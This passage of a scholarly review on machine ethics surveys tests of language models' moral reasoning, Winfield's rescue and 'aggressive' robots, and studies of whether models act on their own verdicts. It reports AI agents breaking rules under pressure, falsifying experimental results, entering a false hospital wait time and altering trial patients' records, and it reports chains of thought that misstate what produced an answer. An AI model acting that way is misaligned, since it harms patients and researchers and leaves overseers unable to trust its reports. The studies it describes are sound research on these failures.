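Moor's standard of persuasive justification resembles a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot distinguish its answers to moral questions from a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, point out that a machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than a person, and they ran a modified version with a language model. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, cite this study among those in which people rated models' moral responses as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones.

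Other researchers have found similar results. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, showed 230 people responses to moral scenarios, some by humans and some by language models. The participants preferred the models' assessments overall but were less likely to agree with a judgement they believed a machine had made. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a 2025 comparison by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

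These models pass something close to the test Moor proposed. But the ratings measure readers' impressions, and fluent, considerate prose may impress readers even when the argument is weak. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people will accept bad moral advice from a model because it sounds convincing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gives this worry some support. Participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, sometimes with an argument and sometimes without, and it swayed them either way. If people follow advice given without reasons, their agreement with reasoned advice is poor evidence that the reasons are good.

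### Finding the relevant facts

A standard description of the refusal case might be that a competent patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Whoever wrote that sentence has already picked out the three facts that matter most. A nurse might instead know that the patient slept badly, that his brother visited on Tuesday, that he has pushed his tablets away again and that he keeps a worn prayer book under his pillow. She has to notice that the book matters and that the brother's visit probably does not, though it might.

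Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests of language models already indicate what matters. Test writers leave out irrelevant background details, use loaded words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit choice. Readers also assume that anything mentioned is relevant. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much these cues help six models.

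The first study used 12 cases from published collections. The models and a group of ordinary people had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, say why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Then 590 raters compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the people on any task, and several did better.

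For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues chose 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added responses from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters. The table compares how well the models and ordinary people identified the relevant features.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
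|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | Better | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better | Worse |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better | Worse |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | Worse |

The differences were modest. On the scale Kilov and colleagues used, GPT-4o's lead in the first experiment means a rater would choose its answer over the human one about 58% of the time. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit, and a rater would choose its answer about 41% of the time. Once the models had listed some features, they were about as good as people at explaining why those features mattered and drawing a conclusion.

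This is the most direct evidence that noticing what matters is harder for some models than reasoning about it, but it has several weaknesses. The cases in the second experiment were new as well as untidy, so the models may have done better on the earlier cases because they had seen them in training. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human responses to each case, so the models were compared with a higher standard than the typical human response. The philosophers did no better than anyone else. Either training in moral philosophy does not help people notice what matters, or it does and the raters could not recognise the difference.

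The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may well be better at this, but neither Zhu and Lazar nor Machidon and colleagues, who tested some newer models, repeated the experiment with untidy cases.

### From a value to an instruction

Someone who has noticed that a patient's refusal rests on his religion still has to work out what respect for him requires. Galatolo and colleagues built a test called AMAeval around this step. They imagine a moral assistant that starts with abstract values, such as loyalty or fairness, because they doubt that any specific rule holds in every situation. The assistant reasons in two stages:

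1. It takes a value and a situation and derives a precept, which is an instruction for that situation.
2. It checks whether the consequences of each possible action satisfy the precept or contradict it.

For the religious patient, the first stage might produce the precept "do not press him again" from the value of respect. Galatolo and colleagues call this stage abduction because the assistant has to look for behaviour that would count as respecting this particular man, and the word "respect" alone doesn't determine what that is. The second stage checks a plan against the precept by deduction. A plan to bring up the antibiotic every morning would contradict it.

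The study tested 18 freely available models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. When the models marked other people's arguments, the best matched the human markers on about 42% of the arguments that derived a precept and 71% of those that applied one. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the first kind of argument had five possible marks and the second only two. When the models then wrote their own arguments, all but one did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. The best scores were 80% for deriving and 98% for applying.

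A trained classifier assigned those last scores. It agreed with human markers only 75% of the time on test arguments, so the exact percentages mean little. Galatolo and colleagues also left out commercial models and "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their result is still plausible because it fits the bioethicists' complaint that applying a principle is the easy part.

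### Marking the reasoning

The largest test so far is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for which 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person's friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria and weighted each from −3, for a point that would ruin a response, to +3, for one that is critically important. A language model then checked which criteria each response met.

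Chiu and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and graded both their chains of thought and their final responses. In their chains of thought, the models met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only about 53% of the criteria on identifying the relevant considerations. They did worst at explaining how the considerations bear on one another. The paper's discussion gives an average of 41.5% for this, though the scores it lists for the 14 models average 47.9%. Skill in mathematics or programming did not predict a good result.

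They also gave models 150 dilemmas with instructions to reason within a particular theory. The models satisfied about two thirds of the criteria for Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. Earlier researchers had struggled to put Kant's test into logic, but here a model attempted it from a description in plain English. These scores don't measure how often the models applied a theory correctly, because a response could meet most of the Kantian criteria and still reach a conclusion that no Kantian would accept.

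Low scores on such a test are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. As a check on the criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. Those arguments averaged about 0.54, where 1 is a perfect score. The comparison is rough, because the experts wrote to a fixed length and covered only a small sample of dilemmas, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect a good answer to meet nearly every criterion.

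Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench makes language models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. Lazar had also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, so the more optimistic paper comes partly from one of the sceptics. The philosophers had written criteria while the models had written answers, and Zhu and Lazar gave both the same task by asking models to write criteria too. On 100 of the dilemmas, the models' criteria covered far more of the philosophers' points than their answers did:

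| Model | Points covered by the model's criteria | Score of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Chiu and colleagues told the philosophers to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

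Zhu and Lazar are right that a good answer can omit many relevant points. Somebody advising a friend about a meal does not list every consideration a philosopher could think of. But Zhu and Lazar's new scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered almost as many of the philosophers' points as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test has probably become too easy. Language models also rewrote the criteria and marked the answers, which may have biased the test towards the kind of answer that language models give.

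Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on structured dilemmas like theirs and still fail in messier settings. Their result is therefore consistent with the experiment on untidy cases. Together, the two suggest that recent models can identify most of the considerations philosophers would raise about a well-described dilemma, but that researchers know much less about how models handle a badly described one. The newest models in any of these tests are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have already released more capable ones.

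### The same verdict for different reasons

Earlier tests, such as the one for Delphi, mostly measured whether a model's verdicts matched people's. Machidon and colleagues examined the reasons behind matching verdicts. They took 500 short moral questions from an existing collection, and three people from a group of five answered each one and chose their reasons from a list. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, did the same. Many of the listed reasons came from a modern version of Ross's duties.

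Those three models agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 88% to 89% of the questions, but they often gave different reasons. In one question, someone says that a driver should pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anyone else, but every model classified it as morally wrong. In general, when people assessed excuses, they most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also mentioned promises much less often than people did.

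The difference could matter in a new case. Suppose the driver had borrowed the car and offered that as the excuse. People would presumably reject this excuse too, since borrowing the car is just as irrelevant to the toll. But if a model's only objection had been to the theft, that objection would no longer apply. Machidon and colleagues did not test follow-up questions like this one, so it is unclear whether the models would answer wrongly.

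People also disagree with each other about reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' reasons by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that either chose. If one chooses harm and respect and the other chooses harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. For everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, while the overlap between two leading models was 0.69. Models thus differ from people only slightly more than people differ from one another, but they tend to differ from people in similar ways. Five annotators from Central Europe are too few to establish how people in general would answer.

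### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A model's explanation may be a good argument for its verdict without describing what led the model to that verdict. Researchers can test for this by changing a detail that ought not to matter. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention that detail, the explanation has left out a cause.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made many such changes to 2,939 real disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Small edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is no more than might happen by chance, because the models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time when they judged the same text again. Retelling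 a dispute from another point of view, with the conflict itself unchanged, altered 24.3% of the verdicts. Sentences about what other people thought also had an effect. The models blamed the narrator more often if she mentioned that most people she had talked to thought she had overreacted.

The form of the question mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where they put the instructions and whether the explanation or the verdict came first, and in one version they gave the models only the story. On a sample of 1,200 texts, a model gave the same verdict in all three versions they compared only 35.7% of the time. They had balanced the sample to make each kind of verdict equally common, which probably gave it a larger share of unclear cases than usual. Even so, a hospital would not want advice about a patient's refusal to depend on whether the nurse or the patient described it, or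 on whether the model was asked to give its reasons first.

These experiments show that something besides the moral facts influences the verdicts, but they do not show that any particular explanation is false. Kasat and colleagues summarise more direct evidence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what caused their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely write chains of thought that do not reflect how they reached their conclusions. This work was not specifically about ethics, but there is no obvious reason for moral explanations to be more accurate.

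Kasat and colleagues looked for mismatches between the reasons and the choices within models' answers. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had other language models classify more than 600 responses according to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The stages run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles. About half of adults reason mainly at the fourth stage, which emphasises law and social order, but 86% of the models' responses were at the fifth or sixth. Most models chose actions that broadly fitted their reasons. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined higher-stage reasoning with choices that the researchers considered more typical of a lower stage. They call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism".

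The high stages are weak evidence of anything hidden, since a model trained on the writings of philosophers would naturally sound like a philosopher. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence, but it depends on assigning stages to choices. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because the same choice can follow from very different ones. In his best-known dilemma, a man might refuse to steal a drug for his dying wife because he fears prison or because he respects everyone's property rights.

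Other researchers have looked inside the models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that used simple methods to read moral categories from a model's internal activity as it processed a text. It also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A category that researchers can read from a model's activity need not affect what the model does, so they have to alter the activity and see whether the verdict changes. Kasat and colleagues mention a 2025 study that disabled parts of a model to identify groups of artificial neurons involved in particular moral categories. This is probably the most promising way to find out which reasons a model uses, but it has not yet produced a method for checking an explanation of an ordinary verdict.

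Stated reasons may well affect a verdict when a model writes them first, because they become part of the text from which it produces the verdict. The evidence shows only that nobody can rely on them to include the causes that mattered. Moor's preferred test has the same limitation. Persuasive justifications are a good sign that a machine can produce moral arguments, but much weaker evidence about how it will decide the next case.

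### People also find their reasons afterwards

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical and the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right, yet none gave its position as a reason. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Defenders of language models can therefore reply that it is unfair to demand more accurate explanations from a machine than from a nurse.

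This reply succeeds against the claim that machines cannot reason morally because their explanations are sometimes invented after the fact, since by that standard most people could not reason morally either. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to use the machine. If a nurse tells her colleagues that she accepted a refusal because the patient's beliefs were long-standing, they can hold her to that reason. If she ignores another patient's long-standing beliefs the next week, they can ask her why, and she may change her mind or her practice. A language model may be harder to hold to its reasons because it may not retain the explanation it gave last week.

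The Andersons' programs had an advantage here, because the condition that GenEth cites for a choice is what determined it. Language models can work directly from an untidy description, but their explanations may leave out factors that influenced their answers.

That problem matters less for moral theorists than for hospitals. Galatolo and colleagues point out that an argument's validity does not depend on its source. If a model offers a new reason for treating minor harm differently from a minor loss of benefit, an ethicist can examine it as she would a student's, whether or not the reason helped produce the model's own verdict.

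## From moral judgement to action

A nurse who concludes that she should talk again to the woman refusing dialysis still has to go back to the bedside before it is too late, even if the ward is busy. Moor likewise expected an explicit ethical agent to act effectively on its ethical knowledge as well as have it. MedEthEx never had to meet this requirement because it only gave advice.

A machine that acts can fail even when its verdicts are correct. It may switch between two acceptable choices until it is too late for either. It may also give the right verdict when asked but act against it during a task. Roboticists observed this indecision in robots in the 2010s, and researchers are now measuring how often language models act against their own verdicts.

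### Winfield's rescue robot

Alan Winfield's experiments with ethical robots began with a small wheeled robot and a hole in the ground. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave the robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. The robot chooses what to do in four steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the position and direction of everyone nearby.
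2. The simulator plays out each action the robot could take next, along with what the others will probably do meanwhile.
3. Another component scores the danger to the robot and to the human in each outcome, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. A rule selects an action from these scores.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a person who is about to walk into a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
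|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that is least dangerous for the human. In this example the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole. A robot that looked after only its own safety would turn left or stand still.

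The rule gives the human absolute priority, so the robot would drive into the hole to spare someone a slightly harder bump. The rule also covers only physical danger, so it leaves out a patient's right to refuse treatment. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought Winfield could claim that the robot attends to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences.

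For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used a second robot as the "human" and marked out a virtual hole 60 cm across, which the second robot could not sense. Every half-second, the simulator could test about 30 possible actions and look ten seconds ahead. When the rescue robot was alone, it always found its way around the hole. When the "human" headed for the hole, the rescue robot left its route and blocked the "human", which turned aside to avoid a collision. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues don't state how many they did.

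The conditions were very favourable because the tracking system gave the robot everyone's position and the programmers had already put the arena's layout into the simulator. In *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a robot outside the laboratory would first have to perceive that someone is at risk, and that the risk would depend on details such as how frail the person is and whether a nurse is present.

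### Two people in danger

In the last set of trials, two "humans" headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot saved both of them 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times.

In a typical failure, the simulator predicted that both would fall in and gave no reason to prefer either. The robot tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014) calls this "dithering" in *On internal models part 2*. The simulator restarted every half-second with no record of earlier choices, so nothing committed the robot to finishing a rescue it had begun.

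Most of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the simulator sometimes detected one danger before the other, and the robot went to that "human" first. Occasionally it then had time to save the second "human" too.

A simple rule, such as choosing the one on the left and sticking with that choice, would probably have prevented most of the dithering. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought people should choose it on ethical grounds rather than for engineering convenience. Because the robot had no rule for breaking ties, its 14 failures are weak evidence for Winfield's later view that it is a fallacy to expect robots to resolve balanced dilemmas better than people do.

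Moral theory is surprisingly little help here. A utilitarian would say that saving either person is equally good and saving neither is much worse, and few other ethicists would disagree. But ranking the two rescues equally gives the robot no way to choose between them. Philosophers have long known this puzzle as Buridan's ass, after the donkey that starves halfway between two identical piles of hay. People usually just pick one, so theorists can leave the matter to common sense, but programmers have to provide a method. Tossing a coin would be fair if the two people were alike in every relevant way, whereas a rule to save the younger person would need a moral defence. This is a small example of the gaps that the Andersons expected programming to expose.

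### One changed line of code

Winfield soon found a more worrying problem with this design. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a game with two buttons, one winning and one losing. A humanoid robot knew which was which, and a second robot, again playing the human, did not. The first robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It predicted where both players would end up after each of these actions and scored each player's position:

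q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the player's distance from the losing button. If we measure it in metres, the score is about 0.08 for a player standing on that button, 0.5 at 25 cm, and almost 1 at a metre. One line of the program determined whose score counted, and Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line.

| Version | What the robot maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
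| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the winning button if the human is heading for the losing one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the winning button, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the losing button if the human is heading for the winning one |

The aggressive robot is exactly as good as the ethical one at predicting what will benefit the human. Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming people require much the same knowledge. A carer who knows what frightens a patient can use that to reassure her or to wear her down.

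They worry that manufacturers could use such robots to exploit vulnerable customers, that users could choose bad settings, and that hackers could turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encrypting the ethical rules would make tampering harder, but they doubt it would stop the most determined attackers. They conclude that there are "serious doubts" about whether it is wise to build ethical decision making into robots whose failures could kill people.

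Their experiment refutes any simple claim that ethical machines are safer, because such a machine is safe only while its goals remain as its designers intended. It is less convincing as an argument against ethics in particular, because most of the danger comes from the robot's ability to predict and influence people, which companies have commercial reasons to build anyway. If they left out the line that makes the human's interests count, the result could resemble the competitive robot.

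Vanderelst and Winfield can still reply that putting a robot's ethics into a few explicit rules gives attackers an easy target. Their argument is a good reason to prefer a lift-door sensor or another simple safety feature where that would be enough. But a robot that has to understand people to do its job needs protection against tampering whether or not it has ethical rules.

### Language models that act

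In Winfield's robot, the evaluation of possible actions directly determines what the robot does. Language models have no such built-in connection between a moral verdict and a choice. The missing connection matters more when developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools to edit files, run programs or send messages over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" in such settings.

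*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents break rules to reach a target. The version with the latest results covers 12 models and 40 invented workplace scenarios, nearly half of them in health care and medical research. In each scenario, the agent had a role, rules and a performance target that conflicted with the rules. It went through the scenario twice, once with instructions to reach the target and once with only an incentive to do so. A panel of language models then judged whether the agent had intentionally broken the rules.

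Nine of the 12 models did so in at least a quarter of their runs. Li and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own violations. Some of their results are:

| Model | Runs with violations | Violations the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 88.6% |
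| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |

Altogether, the models condemned 247 of their 298 violations, or about 83%. Ignorance of ethical rules is therefore a poor explanation for most of this conduct. But a violation is easier to recognise when someone asks about it than in the middle of a task. The tests with untidy stories suggested that some models have trouble picking out what matters when nobody points to it.

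How often the agents broke the rules also depended heavily on the circumstances. In two scenarios they had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and report the result. They broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal application. Presumably the models would have classified falsifying results as wrong in both cases.

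Li and colleagues designed their scenarios to put agents under pressure, so these figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. No person checked the judges' ratings. Newer models committed violations less often than older ones in five of the nine model families compared and more often in four. Only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. Companies have since released more capable models, which may behave differently.

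Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared judgement and action more directly by asking small, freely available models both to judge what someone should do in a situation and to act in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office, where she has to enter the average emergency-room wait. The wait is 38 minutes. If it is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. She can enter the true figure, enter a false one or ask for more time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when put in her position, it entered a false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

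Reblitz-Richardson then looked at 126 scenarios, in most of which the model had sometimes broken the rules and sometimes not. In 19% of the scenarios, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. This share fell to 10% without the temptation and rose to 58% when the model was instructed to take the wrong action.

The 10% shows that temptation is only part of the explanation. The model had reasoned before giving its judgement but had to act at once, and its judgements were not always stable. By this count, the effect of temptation was also small and uncertain, with a margin of error that just extended to zero. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigned to each option, gave clearer evidence of an effect of about five percentage points. Across all the scenarios, including those in which the model was rarely tempted, the effect was about two points.

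The most useful comparison was between two versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta and the research institute Ai2 had each trained further, but differently. Under temptation, Meta's version moved away from its own judgement by about three percentage points, while Ai2's version showed no detectable effect. A model's tendency to act on its moral judgement therefore depends partly on choices that developers make late in training.

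Making models think first does not always help. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes brought actions closer to judgements in both models that had the gap. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that reasoning made the advice of three of the four models match their stated values less well. GPT-4o's agreement score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, compared with about 0.30 for random answers. However, Rakshit and colleagues measured which general values, such as security or achievement, appeared in the advice. A model might have a good reason to leave one of these out, but it is hard to excuse entering a false waiting time after judging that to be wrong.

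### Weakness of will

People also act against their own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will, or akrasia. Socrates thought it was impossible, because someone who does wrong does not really know better. Aristotle disagreed. He thought appetite can stop people from using what they know, as when a man takes another drink although he knows he should stop. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare argued that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something will do it if they can.

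If Socrates or Hare is right, a model that falsifies data after condemning falsification has no real moral judgement, however good its answers are. But the same standard would apply to people. Reblitz-Richardson notes that psychologists have treated the relation between moral judgement and action as a central problem since Augusto Blasi's 1980 review. Unless we say that people who break their own rules have no ethics, we cannot say so about machines on this evidence alone.

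It is still doubtful that language models have weakness of will. A weak-willed person acts on a desire while knowing that the action is wrong. Reblitz-Richardson's models judged and acted in separate sessions, and the models that Li and colleagues studied condemned their violations only afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson cites the closest parallel, reports of models that acknowledged a violation in their reasoning and went ahead anyway.

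Some of the other violations look more like rationalisation. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial found too few who qualified. It decided without evidence that the other patients' files probably contained errors, and changed the records. A person who did this might have convinced herself that she was doing nothing wrong.

Models also fail to act on information they have correctly reported when there is no incentive to ignore it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model navigating a simple maze correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences. Choosing a blocked direction has no apparent benefit, so part of the gap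 between moral judgement and action may come from a general difficulty in using information to choose actions.

These models are best described as having moral knowledge that does not reliably control what they do. This is a lesser fault than having no ethics, but it is still serious in a machine that acts. Programmers can avoid it by making the moral evaluation select the action, as in Winfield's robot. Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a similar approach that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues took in 2014 with what they called an akratic robot. The robot guards a prisoner of war and must choose whether to retaliate when attacked. A separate layer of deontic logic specifies what is forbidden, and engineers can verify that logic formally, but nobody can yet give a similar guarantee for a language model.

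Developers might try to close the gap between moral judgement and action by rewarding models when their verdicts and actions agree. Agolli (2026) explains in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that when an agent holds a belief it judges to be unjustified, the conflict alone does not show whether the belief or the judgement is at fault. Training for agreement could therefore make either one worse. In ethics, a model could achieve perfect agreement by learning to approve of whatever it does.

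When judgement and action conflict, the judgement can also be what needs correcting. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he cannot bring himself to do it, and so he acts better than he judges. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar problem in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who was not present, because reasoning still moved two of the models towards following the rule. In the refusal case, a care robot might judge that hospital policy requires another attempt to persuade the religious man, yet leave him alone. Training it to act on its judgement would then make it treat him worse.

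## What makes a machine an explicit ethical agent

Most people in machine ethics accept Moor's advice to aim for explicit ethical agents, but they disagree about what the term means. Under one definition, MedEthEx is a prime example and a language model is a doubtful case, while under another, the language model probably qualifies and MedEthEx does not. The definition matters to anyone who hopes building ethical machines will improve ethics, because a machine with only built-in safety limits contains no theory for ethicists to examine.

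### Having principles or acting as if

In 2006, Moor described an explicit ethical agent as a machine that represents ethics explicitly and acts effectively on that knowledge. In 2007, he also accepted a machine that only acts "as if it had" general principles, but he dropped this alternative when he restated his description in 2009.

MedEthEx shows how much the looser wording allows. The program's rule covers 18 kinds of patient, so a machine could give exactly the same advice by looking up each answer in a table of 18 entries. That machine would fail the 2006 definition because it contains no principle, but it seems to meet the 2007 definition because it acts as if it had one.

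Nobody could print such a card for every situation a nurse might meet in a year. A machine that handled all of those situations sensibly would almost certainly contain something general that let it do so. The looser wording is therefore too broad for programs with only a few possible inputs, but it causes few problems for systems with a very wide range of inputs.

Moor drew on Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can reason from its physical make-up, from its design, or from the beliefs and goals it would have if it were a rational creature. Dennett calls the last the intentional stance. Moor's example is a word processor, which we might say corrects a misspelling because it believes we should use a different spelling. Moor did not mean that it has beliefs in the way people do. He thought the intentional stance was the most practical way to judge an ethical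 robot's competence, though he accepted that the robot's design and physical workings also provide important evidence.

People can describe almost anything as having beliefs or principles. They can say that a cash machine "believes" customers should not take other people's money, but they don't need to, because anyone can predict what it will do from its checks on the balance and the daily limit. A care robot is a less clear case, because a patient may be able to predict its behavior only by thinking of it as having principles, while an engineer who knows the code may not need to. This fits Moor's admission that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents can be a matter of degree.

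Moor also allowed that one machine could be more than one kind of ethical agent. A care robot could have a sensor that stops its arm near a patient's face and a program that weighs her refusals against the harm she risks. The sensor would make the robot an implicit ethical agent, and the program might also make it an explicit one.

### Giving a principle as the reason

The Andersons adopted Moor's term and added a condition. They thought the machine must make the judgement itself, instead of the programmer, and must also be able to explain why an action is right or wrong by citing an acceptable principle that it is following. In their view, a machine that always judges correctly but has no principle to cite lacks something essential. They gave two practical reasons for this condition. People will question a machine's ability to act ethically, and principles help a machine find the right action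 in situations its designers did not anticipate.

These are good reasons to want principles in a care robot, but weaker reasons to define explicit ethical agents this way. A nurse might nearly always know when to stop pressing a patient, but be able to explain only that it felt wrong to go on. Most people would still think she makes moral decisions. Moor expects even full ethical agents to justify their judgements in many cases, but not all, so the Andersons demand more justification from a machine than Moor does from a human being.

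They could reply that we trust the nurse because we know her record and she is like us in many ways, whereas we have no such reasons to trust a new machine. That is true, but it makes justification a test of whether to trust the machine's decisions, and leaves open whether they are ethical decisions.

### Machines that could do wrong

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, wanted a definition that courts and regulators could use. They objected that Moor's definition depends on how a machine reasons internally, which outsiders often cannot find out, and that it does not specify what "ethical" means. They use the word to refer to a concrete set of expectations about behaviour, whatever theory might support those expectations.

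In their account, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it. An explicit agent evaluates actions itself and might get them wrong. They require two things before they call a machine explicit in a particular choice:

- Some theory about which actions are ethical predicts the machine's behaviour at least partly, and does so better than any other known theory.
- Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

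In their example, a robotic floor cleaner meets a toddler at the top of some stairs. If the manufacturer can prove that the robot will never push the child, it is an implicit ethical agent. If the manufacturer cannot prove this, but the best theory of the robot's behaviour treats pushing toddlers as wrong, it is an explicit ethical agent. A learning machine whose behaviour fits no ethical theory is not an explicit ethical agent, however independently it operates.

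They also give a formal version, in which a robot has several options. *G* is the set of options that people would consider acceptable, *R* is the set that the robot treats as permitted, and *C* is the set that would count as a malfunction. No option in *G* is also in *C*, and if an option is in *G*, so is every option that people consider ethically equivalent to it.

The robot is an implicit ethical agent if:

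1. all the options in *R* are ethically equivalent
2. every option outside *R* is a malfunction
3. every option in *R* is also in *G*.

It is an explicit ethical agent if:

1. whenever an option is in *R*, so is every option that people consider equivalent to it
2. whenever an option is in *G*, so is every option that the robot treats as equivalent to it
3. at least one option is wrong without being a malfunction.

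A robot that meets the first two conditions for an explicit agent groups its options the same way people do, but it may still permit the wrong ones. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this because they are defining a way of deciding, not good behaviour.

They prove that no robot can be both implicit and explicit in the same choice. The proof starts with an option that is wrong but is not a malfunction. If the robot were implicit, every option outside *R* would be a malfunction, so this option would have to be in *R*. But every option in *R* would also be acceptable, so this one could not be wrong.

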